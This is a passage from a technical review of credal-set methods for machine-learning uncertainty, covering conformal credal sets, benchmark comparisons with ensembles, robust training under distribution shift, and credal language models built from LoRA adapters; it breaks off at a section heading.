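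Javanmardi and colleagues ran their main experiment on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which annotators judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They took 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 annotators, used 500 for calibration and 500 for testing, and repeated the experiment with ten random splits. Average coverage met or exceeded the targets of 80%, 90% and 95%. For three example pairs at the 80% level, the sets based on total variation contained 24%, 33% and 31% of all possible distributions. The Dirichlet sets contained 6%, 47% and 8%, so their size varied much more with the input.

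They also tested a classifier trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 labels and used human votes only for calibration and testing. On one image, the classifier strongly favoured cat over dog, while the annotators were almost evenly split. The credal set's wide range of entropies correctly indicated that the confident prediction was unreliable.

The guarantee covers the annotators' votes, which only approximate the true distribution. Javanmardi and colleagues proved that it can extend to the true distribution if the error in the votes has a known limit. For example, suppose the votes change the distance by less than 0.05 in at least 98% of cases. Calibrating for an 8.2% error rate and adding 0.05 to the radius then gives 90% coverage of the true distribution. They acknowledge that choosing these limits is still an open problem in general.

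In the simulations, coverage of the true distribution reached the 90% target in almost every setting, even with a single vote per input. Random votes tend to increase the distances, which makes the sets larger. Using few annotators therefore mainly makes the sets less precise, although this is only an observation and can't be guaranteed without a known limit on the error.

These sets also have no simple formula. For three classes, Javanmardi and colleagues approximated them with a grid of 19,969 distributions, but a grid soon becomes impractical as the number of classes grows.

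### From label distributions back to labels

In *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2024), Caprio, Stutz and colleagues use a conformal credal set to predict labels. They first construct a credal set that contains the label distribution with probability 1 − α. Then they find the smallest set of labels whose lower probability is at least 1 − δ. This label set contains the correct label with probability at least (1 − α)(1 − δ), which is about 90% if α and δ are both 5%.

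The experiments used artificial data, skin conditions that doctors had rated as low, medium or high risk, and three classes of CIFAR-10 images with human votes. Coverage of the label distributions matched the target, and coverage of the labels exceeded it. The label sets were usually smaller than those from an earlier method that also started from a set of distributions. But ordinary conformal sets adapted to ambiguous labels are also generally smaller than that method's, and the experiments didn't include them, so the results don't show an improvement over ordinary conformal prediction.

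Caprio, Stutz and colleagues also propose using the credal set to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. In two skin cases, the lower entropy was 0 and the upper entropy was about 1, and they concluded that all the uncertainty was epistemic. However, the way they build the set makes the lower entropy 0 whenever the set is non-empty, even if the doctors' disagreement could never be resolved. They score a distribution by averaging the scores of its labels and keep every distribution whose average is high enough. If any distribution qualifies, so does the one that gives the best-scoring label probability 1, and that distribution has zero entropy.

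*Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) addresses the related problem of finding the smallest label sets that are valid for every distribution in a predicted credal set. The credal predictor trains on ordinary labels, and tens to a few hundred examples with label distributions are often enough for calibration. The data requirement is therefore manageable for an organisation that can pay several annotators to label a small sample.

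*CREDO* (2026) describes a regression method in which the credal set accounts for differences between inputs before calibration. Suppose one model gives an interval of 10 to 20, the credal set of plausible models widens it to 8 to 23, and calibration adds 1 at each end, giving a final interval of 7 to 24. A user can see how much of the width comes from randomness in the outcome, disagreement between plausible models, and the correction for past errors. The conformal guarantee applies only to the final interval, so any of the three parts may be wrong.

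*Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) removes the need for annotators. A small model's prediction is the centre of the credal set, and a large model's predictions on unlabelled data determine the radius. This is useful when the large model is too expensive to run on every input. But this calibration measures only the small model's distance from the large one, so the credal set can miss the true distribution whenever the large model is wrong.

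## Comparisons with ensembles and Bayesian neural networks

A credal method can beat a deep ensemble because its networks are more accurate, because the formula for its uncertainty score is better, or because a set of distributions is more informative than a weighted list. Only the last reason would support using credal sets, but most published comparisons change all three factors at once.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

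In selective prediction, for example, accuracy can distort a comparison. Researchers usually summarise a classifier's performance by the area under its accuracy-rejection curve, which plots accuracy against the share of cases the classifier refuses. This area is the average accuracy over all refusal rates.

Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time. If it refuses cases at random, its accuracy-rejection curve is flat and the area under it is 0.90. If its uncertainty score ranks every error above every correct answer, accuracy reaches 1 after it has refused 10% of cases, and the area is 0.995. In general, a classifier with accuracy *a* and perfect ranking has an area of *a*(1 − ln *a*). But a classifier that is right 99.5% of the time also has an area of 0.995 when it refuses at random, so a comparison between different networks may reward accuracy instead of good uncertainty estimates.

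A comparison can use the same networks' predictions for both representations, but not the same uncertainty measure, because a formula that needs weights does not apply to a credal set, which has none. The closest alternative is to try several measures for each representation and compare the best results.

In an early comparison in 2021, Shaker and Hüllermeier tested Bayesian and credal versions of random forests with ten decision trees on standard tabular datasets. The Bayesian version weighted each tree by how well it fitted the data. The credal version also let each tree's prior weight vary between half and twice the uniform weight. The accuracy-rejection curves were almost indistinguishable when total uncertainty was the score. When epistemic uncertainty was the score, the generalised Hartley measure seemed to do better than mutual information, while the entropy difference did poorly.

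### One list of predictions, two representations

Wang and colleagues extended this approach to neural networks in February 2026. They represented the same predictions in two ways, with equal weights and with probability intervals. Both versions predicted the class with the highest average probability, so their accuracy before any refusals was identical.

The lists came from six families of models. Two were approximate Bayesian neural networks, each giving ten predictions per input. One learns a Gaussian distribution over the weights, and the other, Monte Carlo dropout, randomly switches off parts of the network at each prediction. The third was a deep ensemble of five networks. The other three were four-member ensembles that share parameters or computation to use fewer resources. Wang and colleagues trained every model ten times and tested three measures for each representation on 14 benchmarks,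 six for selective prediction and eight for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection.

These are the averages over all six families on four of the benchmarks. The first column of figures gives the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, and the others give the AUROC:

| Measure | Shifted tissue images | CIFAR-10 or house numbers | CIFAR-10 or clothing | Clean or corrupted ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
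| *Equal weights* | | | | |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.9683 | 0.817 | 0.873 | 0.851 |
| Label-wise variance | 0.9669 | 0.769 | 0.847 | 0.830 |
| Mutual information | 0.9637 | 0.766 | 0.864 | 0.825 |
| *Credal set* | | | | |
| Generalised Hartley | 0.9680 | 0.830 | 0.880 | 0.856 |
| Maximum mean imprecision | 0.9680 | 0.804 | 0.863 | 0.846 |
| Entropy difference | 0.9613 | 0.780 | 0.874 | 0.793 |

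On selective prediction, the best measures of the two kinds never differed by more than 0.0003, or three correct answers in 10,000. Wang and colleagues explain that different measures often lead to refusals on the same cases, and that the networks were already so accurate that refusals could add little. In their significance tests on the shifted tissue images, Wasserstein distance beat all five other measures in all six families, but an advantage this small has little practical value. The tests could detect it because the measures shared the same networks, which makes even a tiny difference detectable if it is consistent.

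The study also omits the simplest baseline, which is to rank cases by the highest average probability or the entropy of the average distribution. It ranks them only by epistemic uncertainty, so it doesn't show whether either representation helps a system abstain better than ordinary confidence would.

The differences were larger on OOD detection. A credal measure had the highest average on all eight benchmarks (the Hartley measure on seven and the entropy difference on one). Its lead over the best measure that uses weights ranged from 0.003 to 0.018.

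The choice of measure mattered more than the representation. On CIFAR-10 and house numbers, the Hartley measure scored 0.065 higher than mutual information, but replacing mutual information with Wasserstein distance closed four-fifths of this gap with the same representation. The Hartley measure's lowest score with any family, 0.807, was above mutual information's highest, 0.794. The family can matter more on other data. When the unfamiliar inputs were ships from other collections, the Hartley measure scored 0.752 with the Gaussian method and 0.940 with one of the ensembles that needed less compute.

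The entropy difference had the lowest average on eight of the 14 benchmarks, including all six for selective prediction. Numerical errors can't explain its poor results on the tissue images, because those images have only two classes and an exact formula exists for that case.

The Hartley measure was successful, but it takes too long to compute when there are many classes. Wang and colleagues suggest maximum mean imprecision as an alternative with a fast approximation, but it scored below Wasserstein distance on all eight OOD benchmarks. The small advantage of credal sets in this study therefore depends on measures that are either slow to compute or unreliable.

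### The *probly* benchmark

Hofman and colleagues compared many more methods in November 2026 but did not always hold the networks fixed. They used ten networks for the ensembles and repeated each experiment three times. "Near" OOD inputs, such as CIFAR-100 photographs shown to a CIFAR-10 network, resemble the training classes more than "far" inputs, such as handwritten digits or textures.

| Method | CIFAR-10: selective | Near OOD | Far OOD | ImageNet: selective | Near OOD | Far OOD |
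|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.993 | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.997 | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.982 | 0.828 | 0.835 | 0.930 | 0.748 | 0.778 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.997 | 0.918 | 0.952 | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 |
| Credal ensembling | 0.997 | 0.918 | 0.951 | 0.931 | 0.800 | 0.825 |
| Relative likelihood | 0.996 | 0.917 | 0.951 | 0.927 | 0.806 | 0.827 |
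| Credal Bayesian | 0.988 | 0.872 | 0.898 | 0.934 | 0.800 | 0.823 |
| Interval network | 0.988 | 0.753 | 0.812 | 0.921 | 0.754 | 0.755 |
| Decalibration | 0.988 | 0.616 | 0.600 | 0.860 | 0.644 | 0.678 |

The deep ensemble and the credal wrapper tie on selective prediction with CIFAR-10, and the ensemble leads by 0.005 on ImageNet. Both methods rank cases by total uncertainty, which is the entropy of the average prediction for the ensemble and the upper entropy for the wrapper. The wrapper also chooses classes by the intersection probability instead of the average, so its slightly lower result on ImageNet could come from different predicted classes as well as from a different ranking of cases.

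The single network is 0.004 behind the ensemble on CIFAR-10 and 0.008 behind on ImageNet, and Hofman and colleagues call it "highly competitive" on this task. It is clearly weaker on OOD detection, where the credal wrapper leads the deep ensemble by 0.017 to 0.024 on CIFAR-10 and 0.008 to 0.017 on ImageNet.

The credal Bayesian method beats the ordinary Bayesian neural network in every column, but this comparison is less fair because the credal method combines ten Bayesian networks with different priors and is compared with only one. A fair test would also treat the ten as a weighted list, which might account for the whole improvement.

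The scores of credal ensembling and the credal wrapper differ by at most 0.003. In this benchmark, credal ensembling discarded no predictions, so its set contained all mixtures of the networks' outputs, while the wrapper used the larger set defined by the intervals. The extra distributions apparently do little harm to the scores.

### How much of the lead comes from the measure

The credal wrapper used the deep ensemble's trained networks, so better networks can't explain its advantage in out-of-distribution detection. But the ensemble's uncertainty was measured with mutual information and the wrapper's with the entropy difference, so the results reflect differences in both the representation and the measure.

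The deep ensembles in the comparison by Wang and colleagues help to separate the two, because they have scores for all these measures on the same networks:

| Measure | CIFAR-10 or house numbers | CIFAR-10 or clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.782 | 0.885 |
| Entropy difference | 0.795 | 0.891 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.833 | 0.891 |
| Generalised Hartley | 0.845 | 0.897 |

As in *probly*, the entropy difference beats mutual information here. But Wasserstein distance, which keeps the weights, does much better than the entropy difference on house numbers and equally well on clothing. If the same holds for the networks in *probly*, a different measure could close most or all of the gap between the deep ensemble and the credal wrapper on CIFAR-10. The Hartley measure might then give the credal set a smaller lead.

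Hofman and colleagues also tested the ensemble with label-wise variance and with a measure based on zero-one loss. Because of that loss, the second measure is 0 whenever all the networks favour the same class. On far out-of-distribution inputs for CIFAR-10, the two measures scored about 0.92 and 0.84, compared with 0.93 for mutual information. Hofman and colleagues conclude that benchmarks should state the measure as explicitly as the method. They didn't test Wasserstein distance, which is the most important omission.

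The credal wrapper's lead over the ensemble on ImageNet is harder to explain, since Wang and colleagues used no dataset with more than ten classes. The lead in far OOD score is 0.008, a third of the 0.024 that a single network gained from temperature scaling (from 0.779 to 0.803). Temperature scaling divides all of the network's logits by one constant, which is the same for every input and so adds no information about which inputs are unfamiliar. A gain of this size can come simply from changing how the score weights the predicted probabilities.

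### Cheap methods that fail

Decalibration's far OOD score on CIFAR-10 is only 0.600, compared with 0.912 for an ordinary network. Its intervals add no information to the single prediction, and measuring uncertainty by the entropy difference, as the benchmark did for several other credal methods, can lose some of the information in that prediction.

With two classes and the same limits as before, −0.3 and 0.3, the interval's entropy difference is only 0.02 for a prediction of 0.5 but 0.17 for a prediction of 0.9. The score therefore assigns more epistemic uncertainty to the more confident prediction. If unfamiliar inputs tend to produce evenly spread predictions, many of them will get low scores.

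The interval network, which is based on CreINN, also does worse than the single network in every column. Methods that use distributions and need little compute can fail just as badly. An ensemble of ten output layers on one shared network scored 0.498 on far OOD inputs for CIFAR-10, no better than guessing. Deep deterministic uncertainty, which measures how common an input's internal features were in training, needs only one network and scored 0.935, ahead of the deep ensemble. But on ImageNet its score fell to 0.798 for far inputs and 0.681 for near ones.

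Training the ensembles took about eight to ten times as long as training one network: 25 hours instead of 3 on ImageNet, and 5 hours instead of 30 minutes on CIFAR-10. A user who already has an ensemble can add a credal wrapper without further training, but each prediction then requires a search for the highest entropy. A user with one network has to decide whether the improvement justifies the extra computation. For selective prediction on ImageNet, the improvement is less than one percentage point in average accuracy.

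### Choosing which data to label

In active learning, a system starts with a few labelled examples and repeatedly chooses others for a human to label. Epistemic uncertainty ought to be a good guide to this choice, especially when measured by mutual information.

Hofman and colleagues compared such choices with margin sampling, which picks the inputs with the smallest gap between the two most probable classes. It needs only one ordinary network. They used a dataset of printed letters described by numerical features, a synthetic dataset with five classes, and CIFAR-10. The figures are accuracies averaged over the rounds of labelling:

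| Method | Letters | Synthetic | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, random choice | 0.934 | 0.875 | 0.794 |
| Single network, margin sampling | 0.959 | 0.890 | 0.815 |
| Deep ensemble, epistemic | 0.960 | 0.783 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble, total | 0.959 | 0.857 | 0.843 |
| Credal wrapper, epistemic | 0.956 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Credal wrapper, total | 0.960 | 0.858 | 0.835 |

On the synthetic data, every credal and second-order method did worse than a single network with randomly chosen examples. The credal wrapper's epistemic score was less harmful than mutual information, but total uncertainty was better than either. Hofman and colleagues suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high near class boundaries, where new labels are useful.

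The paper reports that no method beat margin sampling on the two tabular datasets. Its figures show small exceptions on the letters dataset, where Monte Carlo dropout reached 0.963, but the best result there, 0.971, still came from margin sampling, with a network trained on slightly softened labels.

The ensembles beat a single network with margin sampling on CIFAR-10, but mainly because they are better classifiers. They matched the single network even with randomly chosen examples. These results give little reason to prefer credal sets for choosing data and also weaken the practical case for mutual information.

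### A single score for accuracy and imprecision

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* takes a different approach. It converts the predictions of Bayesian, ensemble, evidential and belief-function models into credal sets and gives each set the score

distance from the correct label + λ × imprecision,

where a lower score is better and the user chooses λ. Imprecision is the generalised Hartley measure, here with natural logarithms. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the label to the nearest corner of the set. When the label gives one class probability 1, this is just minus the logarithm of that class's upper probability. If the correct class has an upper probability of 0.7, for example, the distance is 0.36.

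On CIFAR-10, a deep ensemble of 15 networks ranked first for every tested λ from 0.1 to 0.9. At λ = 1, a random-set network, which outputs a belief function, ranked first with 0.407, ahead of a Bayesian neural network with 0.409 and the ensemble with 0.415. With 10,000 test images, these differences are within sampling error. The networks also differed greatly in accuracy, from 59% for the evidential model to 94% for the ensemble, so the ranking doesn't measure the value of any representation on its own.

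The framework's ranking leaves out models that predict a single distribution. The ensemble's credal set had an average distance of 0.031 and an imprecision of 0.385, while the single distribution obtained by averaging the ensemble's predictions had a distance of 0.195 and no imprecision. By the framework's own score, the credal set is therefore better than the averaged prediction only if λ is below about 0.43.

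A small λ causes the opposite problem, because it penalizes imprecision too little. A vacuous set always includes the correct label, so its distance is 0, and with ten classes its imprecision is ln 10, or 2.30. At λ = 0.1 its score is therefore 0.23, which is lower, and so better, than the 0.26 of a Bayesian neural network with 89% accuracy. The evidential model, whose sets were almost vacuous, also ranked above that network.

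The paper recommends a large λ for self-driving cars because they cannot refuse to act. A large λ favours models that report little imprecision, but a model may report little because it is overconfident. A car that must act still needs a signal for when to slow down, so the recommendation seems risky unless a separate test shows that the narrow sets are accurate.

### What OOD detection measures

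Credal sets have their clearest advantage on OOD detection, so the case for them depends heavily on whether that task measures epistemic uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues give the usual reason for thinking it does, which is that an input from a distribution absent from the training data is the standard example of ignorance.

The objection is that OOD detection concerns where an input came from, while a classifier estimates which class it belongs to. A network trained on ten classes of animals and vehicles has no correct class for a photograph of a house number. The credal set therefore has no true distribution to contain, and its width cannot measure how far the prediction is from such a distribution. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that OOD detection based on epistemic uncertainty has known limitations, citing a 2025 position paper by Li and others whose title states that supervised classifiers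 "answer the wrong questions" for this task.

The mismatch also occurs when a correct class exists. Some of the OOD images in the ship benchmarks are ordinary test images with added noise, frost, fog or raindrops. If the noise hides the features that distinguish two kinds of ship, even a perfect model would be unsure which kind the image shows. That uncertainty is aleatoric, but the benchmark rewards a high epistemic score. Conversely, a clear photograph of a familiar ship from a new collection may be easy to classify, so a low epistemic score would be reasonable, but it would count against the method.

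The familiar inputs can also make the task too easy. Hofman and colleagues note that CIFAR-10 seems to contain little aleatoric uncertainty. When few familiar images are ambiguous, a score for total uncertainty can distinguish them from unfamiliar ones nearly as well as a purely epistemic score. This may be why a single network, which doesn't represent epistemic uncertainty, reaches 0.912.

Success at OOD detection also doesn't guarantee success at other tasks. The relative likelihood method had the highest near OOD score on ImageNet, but in active learning on the synthetic data its epistemic score reached only 0.480, compared with 0.875 for random choice. The datasets and networks differed, so the contrast is only suggestive. Hofman and colleagues expect such conflicts because the tasks test different things, and they recommend choosing the method that does best on the task the user needs.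 For users who need one method for all three tasks, they recommend deep ensembles.

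## Prediction when the data distribution shifts

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tests only whether a system can detect unfamiliar inputs, not whether it can classify them. When the whole distribution shifts, for example because a hospital buys a new scanner, every input may look slightly unfamiliar, and a system that rejected them all would be useless. The system has to stay accurate, or at least maintain its stated coverage. A credal set can help here if it contains the data distributions that the system might encounter, rather than the possible label distributions for one input.

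### Learning for the worst distribution in a set

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training data. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) instead minimises the highest expected loss over a set of data distributions. It uses the same worst-case rule as gamma-maximin, but to choose a model rather than an answer.

Suppose that 90% of the wildlife camera's photographs come from the daytime and 10% from the night, and that there are two candidate models:

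| | Day error | Night error | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4% | 40% | 7.6% | 40% |
| Model B | 10% | 15% | 10.5% | 15% |

Minimising the average error selects A, while minimising the worst-group error selects B. Checking the day and night groups is enough, because the error on any mixture of day and night photographs lies between the errors on the two groups.

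If the distribution doesn't shift, B's error is 2.9 percentage points higher than A's. B has the lower error only when night photographs make up more than about 19% of the total. Which model DRO selects therefore depends on the size of the set. If the set allows a night share of up to 15%, the worst-case errors are 9.4% for A and 10.75% for B, so DRO also selects A. If it allows up to 30%, they are 14.8% and 11.5%, and DRO selects B.

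B's 15% limit holds only for mixtures of these day and night photographs. In fog, B might be wrong half the time and do worse than A. Adding fog to the set would require data or assumptions about foggy photographs, and the resulting model might be worse than B both by day and at night.

### Ensembles trained for different amounts of shift

*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Faza and colleagues, 2026) uses DRO to make ensemble members differ. In its method, CreDRO, each network learns only from the fraction δ of each batch on which its loss is highest. This approximates DRO over all distributions that give no training example more than 1/δ times its original weight. The values of δ are evenly spaced from 0.5 to 1, so with batches of 128, five networks learn from 64, 80, 96, 112 and 128 examples per batch. The lowest and highest probabilities that the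 networks assign to each class then define its probability interval, as in the credal wrapper.

Even the most pessimistic network accounts for no more than a doubling of a group's share, such as night photographs rising from 10% to 20%. Every distribution in the set is a reweighting of the training photographs, so none includes conditions absent from them, such as a new scanner or fog. Wang and colleagues argue that the hardest examples may come from minority groups, and that training on them therefore simulates a possible shift.

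Most of their results concern detection. These are AUROC scores for distinguishing CIFAR-10 photographs from five other collections, with five networks per method:

| Method | House numbers | Places | CIFAR-100 | Clothing | ImageNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.924 | 0.891 | 0.894 | 0.923 | 0.877 | 0.902 |
| CreDRO's networks without a credal set | 0.953 | 0.903 | 0.905 | 0.931 | 0.889 | 0.916 |
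| Credal wrapper | 0.938 | 0.904 | 0.904 | 0.941 | 0.888 | 0.915 |
| Relative likelihood | 0.943 | 0.904 | 0.903 | 0.943 | 0.887 | 0.916 |
| Credal deep ensemble | 0.932 | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.941 | 0.882 | 0.911 |
| CreDRO | 0.966 | 0.916 | 0.914 | 0.951 | 0.898 | 0.929 |

Robust training adds 0.014 to the average with either kind of score, and credal scoring adds 0.013 with either kind of training. As in the *probly* benchmark, the gain from credal scoring may come from replacing mutual information with the entropy difference rather than from the credal set. Training CreDRO took 6,568 seconds, only 5% longer than the 6,260 seconds for an ordinary ensemble.

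It is less clear whether the assumed shifts explain the gain from training. When Wang and colleagues raised the lowest δ from 0.5 to 0.9, so that all the networks trained on nearly the same examples, the score on house numbers fell by 0.005 and the other four scores stayed the same. Choosing hard examples does seem to matter. With 10% of the training labels wrong, CreDRO scored 0.922 on house numbers, while a version that gave extra weight to random examples scored 0.887.

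The clearest accuracy result is for data that have not shifted. An ensemble of 20 CreDRO networks classified 96.4% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, compared with 95.7% for a deep ensemble. Robustness therefore did not reduce accuracy here, unlike in the example with two groups. This may be because a large network can fit hard examples without fitting easy ones less well. The higher accuracy may also explain part of CreDRO's lead in detection.

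The tissue images from new scanners (Camelyon17) are a closer test of accuracy under shift. When each method refused its most uncertain cases, CreDRO had the highest average accuracy on the rest, both before and after adjusting for differences in initial accuracy. This is encouraging, but no theorem explains it, because the new scanners lie outside the set of distributions used in training.

### Letting the user choose how cautious to be

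The engineer who trains a model often doesn't know where others will use it or how much risk they will accept. In *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning*, Singh, Chau and colleagues (2024) propose letting the user, whom they call the operator, decide how much risk to accept. The training data come from several domains, such as different hospitals, and the credal set consists of mixtures of their distributions.

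The operator expresses caution through a number λ from 0 to 1, which selects a conditional value-at-risk, the average loss over the worst share 1 − λ of the domains. If four hospitals have error rates of 2%, 4%, 6% and 20%, this average is 8% at λ = 0, 13% at λ = 0.5 and 20%, the worst hospital's rate, at λ = 1. The network takes λ as an extra input, so the operator can change λ after training. At each training step, the algorithm looks for the mix of λ values with the smallest combined gradient. Singh and colleagues proved that a small enough step based on this mix improves the result for some λ without worsening it for any.

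They also bound how far the model falls short of the best possible one for the operator's λ. The bound shrinks with more examples per domain and more sampled values of λ. The proof assumes that the combined loss is a linear function of the domains' losses, but conditional value-at-risk is generally not linear, because its weights depend on which domains are currently worst. The bound also does not cover new domains that are not mixtures of the old ones.

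In the main experiment, the task was to distinguish the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The digits were coloured, and colour predicted the class in opposite directions in different domains. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Training | Common colour pattern | Uninformative colour | Reversed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 96.1 | 59.2 | 28.3 |
| Worst-group loss | 54.1 | 64.5 | 75.5 |
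| Imprecise learning | 95.8 | 69.5 | 70.3 |

The first two rows show that robustness comes with a loss of accuracy on the common pattern. The last row combines different settings, with λ = 0 for the common pattern and λ near 1 for the other two, so it doesn't show that imprecise learning avoids this loss. To choose λ, an operator has to know which kind of data to expect. An operator who knows this could also switch between the first two models and get 96.1% and 75.5% at the two extremes, better than imprecise learning in both cases. The advantage of imprecise learning is that one model covers the whole range and does better in the middle.

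Singh and colleagues tested a real change over time in bicycle rentals by training models on one year and testing them on the next. The largest regret, meaning how much worse a model did than one trained for the operator's own λ, was 0.42 for imprecise learning, 0.66 for worst-case training and 4.81 for average-case training. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that operators may find it hard to state their λ and that imprecise learning needs more computation.

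### Credal learning theory

Statistical learning theory gives upper limits on a model's error, usually assuming that all the data come from one distribution. In *Credal Learning Theory*, Caprio, Sultana and colleagues (2024) instead assume that several training sets come from different distributions. A credal set built from these training sets must contain the distribution that produces the next dataset.

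In the simplest case, there is a finite list of classifiers, and one of them makes no errors under P. The learner chooses the classifier with the fewest errors on n labelled examples from P. With probability at least 95%, its error rate is at most

(ln B + ln 20) / n,

where B is the number of classifiers whose error rate exceeds this limit under at least one extreme point of the credal set. The classical limit uses the number of all the classifiers in place of B, so knowing the credal set can only help.

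In the experiments, all on artificial data, it helped very little. With 100 classifiers and ten examples, B was 86, and the limit fell from 0.760 to 0.745. With 500 examples, the limit fell from 0.0152 to 0.01516.

This theorem concerns a model fitted to data from the new distribution, so it doesn't show that an old model stays accurate after a shift. To limit the error on a different distribution in the credal set, Caprio and colleagues add the set's diameter, the largest total variation distance between two members, to the original limit. In their first experiment, the extreme points are normal distributions with means of −5, 0 and 5 and a standard deviation of 1. These hardly overlap, so the diameter is almost 1 and the limit on the error rate exceeds 100%. With means of −0.1, 0 and 0.1, the diameter is about 0.08, and the limit after 500 examples is about 9.5%. A wide set is more likely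 to contain the next distribution, but it makes the limit too high to be useful for a model that has to work after a shift.

Caprio and colleagues leave two tasks to future work, which are guaranteeing that the credal set contains the new distribution and testing on real data. *Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty* (2024) considers a single training set and concludes that even the assumption that an error-free classifier exists can be extended to credal sets in more than one way.

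### Conformal guarantees under shift

A shift breaks the exchangeability that conformal prediction relies on. In the earlier example, coverage was 85% for day photographs and 35% for night ones, which gave 80% overall when a tenth of the photographs were taken at night. If half are taken at night, overall coverage falls to 60%, although the classifier and the photographs within each group have not changed.

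Weighting can correct this when only the frequency of different inputs changes and the labels still depend on the inputs in the same way. Each calibration score gets a weight equal to the new frequency of its kind of input divided by the old frequency, which here is 5 for night photographs and 5/9 for day ones. Suppose that only the highest of the nine calibration scores, 0.90, belongs to a night photograph. For a new day photograph, the threshold for 80% coverage rises from 0.85 to 0.90, so the prediction set grows or stays the same. For a new night photograph, the total weight includes the photograph's own weight of 5, and the nine calibration scores make up only 65% of that total. No threshold reaches 80%, so the set has to include every label.

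Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, point out that weighting depends on accurate estimates of these frequency ratios. It also can't help with inputs such as foggy photographs if the calibration data contain none. They instead guarantee coverage for every distribution in a ball around the original one. The ball allows small changes that move each score by at most ε, and it also allows a share ρ of the cases to change arbitrarily. The threshold must then cover a share ρ more of the original scores, plus a margin of ε:

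new threshold = (original threshold for coverage 1 − α + ρ) + ε.

With many scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, the ordinary threshold for 80% coverage is 0.80. If ε = 0.03 and ρ = 0.1, coverage at that threshold could fall to 67%. The new threshold is 0.93. If the distribution doesn't shift, the sets built with this new threshold cover 93% of cases and are larger than necessary.

Once ρ reaches the permitted error rate α, here 20%, the arbitrary changes alone could account for all the permitted errors, so the set must include every label. The increase in night photographs lowered coverage by 20 percentage points. A ball with ε = 0 would need a ρ of at least 0.2 to contain that shift, so its sets would include every label. Weighting, which uses the specific form of the shift, still gave a finite threshold for day photographs. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies the same two adjustments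 to safe planning.

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) compares how conformal prediction and distributionally robust optimization (DRO) adjust a score threshold when there is no shift. Conformal prediction moves to a higher-ranked score, while DRO adds a margin to the score's value. If the two highest scores are 0.85 and 4, moving up one rank raises the threshold from 0.85 to 4, but a margin of 0.05 raises it only to 0.90. The margin is better here if it is large enough, but choosing it safely requires knowledge of the unknown distribution. Under a shift, Long and colleagues assume for both methods that the distance between the old and new distributions has a known limit.

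In *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) accept some loss of coverage to get smaller prediction sets. They combine weighting with training that brings the old and new score distributions closer together. On six datasets, they reduced the gap between target and actual coverage to 3.2%, with sets 37% smaller on average than those of a worst-case method. A 90% target might then mean about 87% actual coverage, which would be acceptable for many uses but not where 90% is a strict requirement. If a user can label enough examples from the new distribution, calibrating on them is simpler than any of these methods, because it restores the ordinary guarantee however large the shift is.

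## Language models and high-stakes applications

Credal methods are harder to apply to language models than to image classifiers. An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, but a language model generates its answer as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different outcomes for the model although they mean the same, so a probability interval for one exact wording is a poor measure of the model's uncertainty about the answer. Ensembles are also less practical, because training five or ten separate large models, as is done with image networks, is too expensive for most users.

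### From wordings to meanings

The usual solution to the first problem is semantic entropy. It involves sampling several answers to the same question and using a second model to group answers that imply each other. The groups then serve as the classes for calculating entropy. If 12 of 16 answers mean Paris and four mean Lyon, the entropy is 0.81 bits. If all 16 mean Paris, the entropy is 0, however they are worded.

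Hofman and colleagues include semantic entropy in *probly* as a measure of total uncertainty. An even split between two meanings can mean that the model doesn't know the answer or that the question has two correct answers. If the model repeats the same mistake in all 16 answers, the entropy is 0.

### Five adapters as a credal set

*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* reduces the computing resources an ensemble needs by using LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights trained while the rest of the model stays fixed. Each adapter took about an hour to train on one graphics processor. The five adapters differ in the layers they modify, their size, their learning rate and their random sample of the training data. The credal set contains all mixtures of the adapters' predictions.

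The CLLM system extends several partial answers at once. It drops a partial answer when its upper probability falls below the lower probability of some complete answer, and it keeps at most eight at each step. Two complete answers count as one meaning only if all five adapters classify them as equivalent. Each adapter's probability for a meaning is the sum of its probabilities for the wordings of that meaning. Answers that the system never wrote out could have any meaning, so it adds their probability to the upper bound of every meaning.

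In one example, a passage describes Diwali, and the question is what families make for it. The probability that the answer starts with "special" ranges from 0.03 to 0.94, mainly because some adapters give more probability to a capital letter. But all the adapters treat the five complete answers, such as "special food" and "special holiday meals", as having the same meaning. The lower probability of this meaning is 0.776, and the unwritten answers have a probability of at most 0.224, so the system commits to this meaning.

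CLLM then applies interval dominance to the meanings. It commits only if a single meaning survives and that meaning's lower probability is at least as high as the largest unwritten probability.

The paper emphasises that this rule has no threshold to tune, but in practice it is close to a threshold of 1/2 on the lower probability. If every adapter gives a meaning a probability above 1/2, less than 1/2 remains for everything else, so the system always commits. It can commit below 1/2 only if the remaining probability is divided among other meanings. In tests on 2,250 questions, the rule and the threshold differed only nine times. The number of adapters also matters, as the number of networks does for a credal wrapper. When the rule used only the first token of the answer, Llama committed on 39% of questions with two adapters and 27% with five.

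### Comparison with the same adapters averaged

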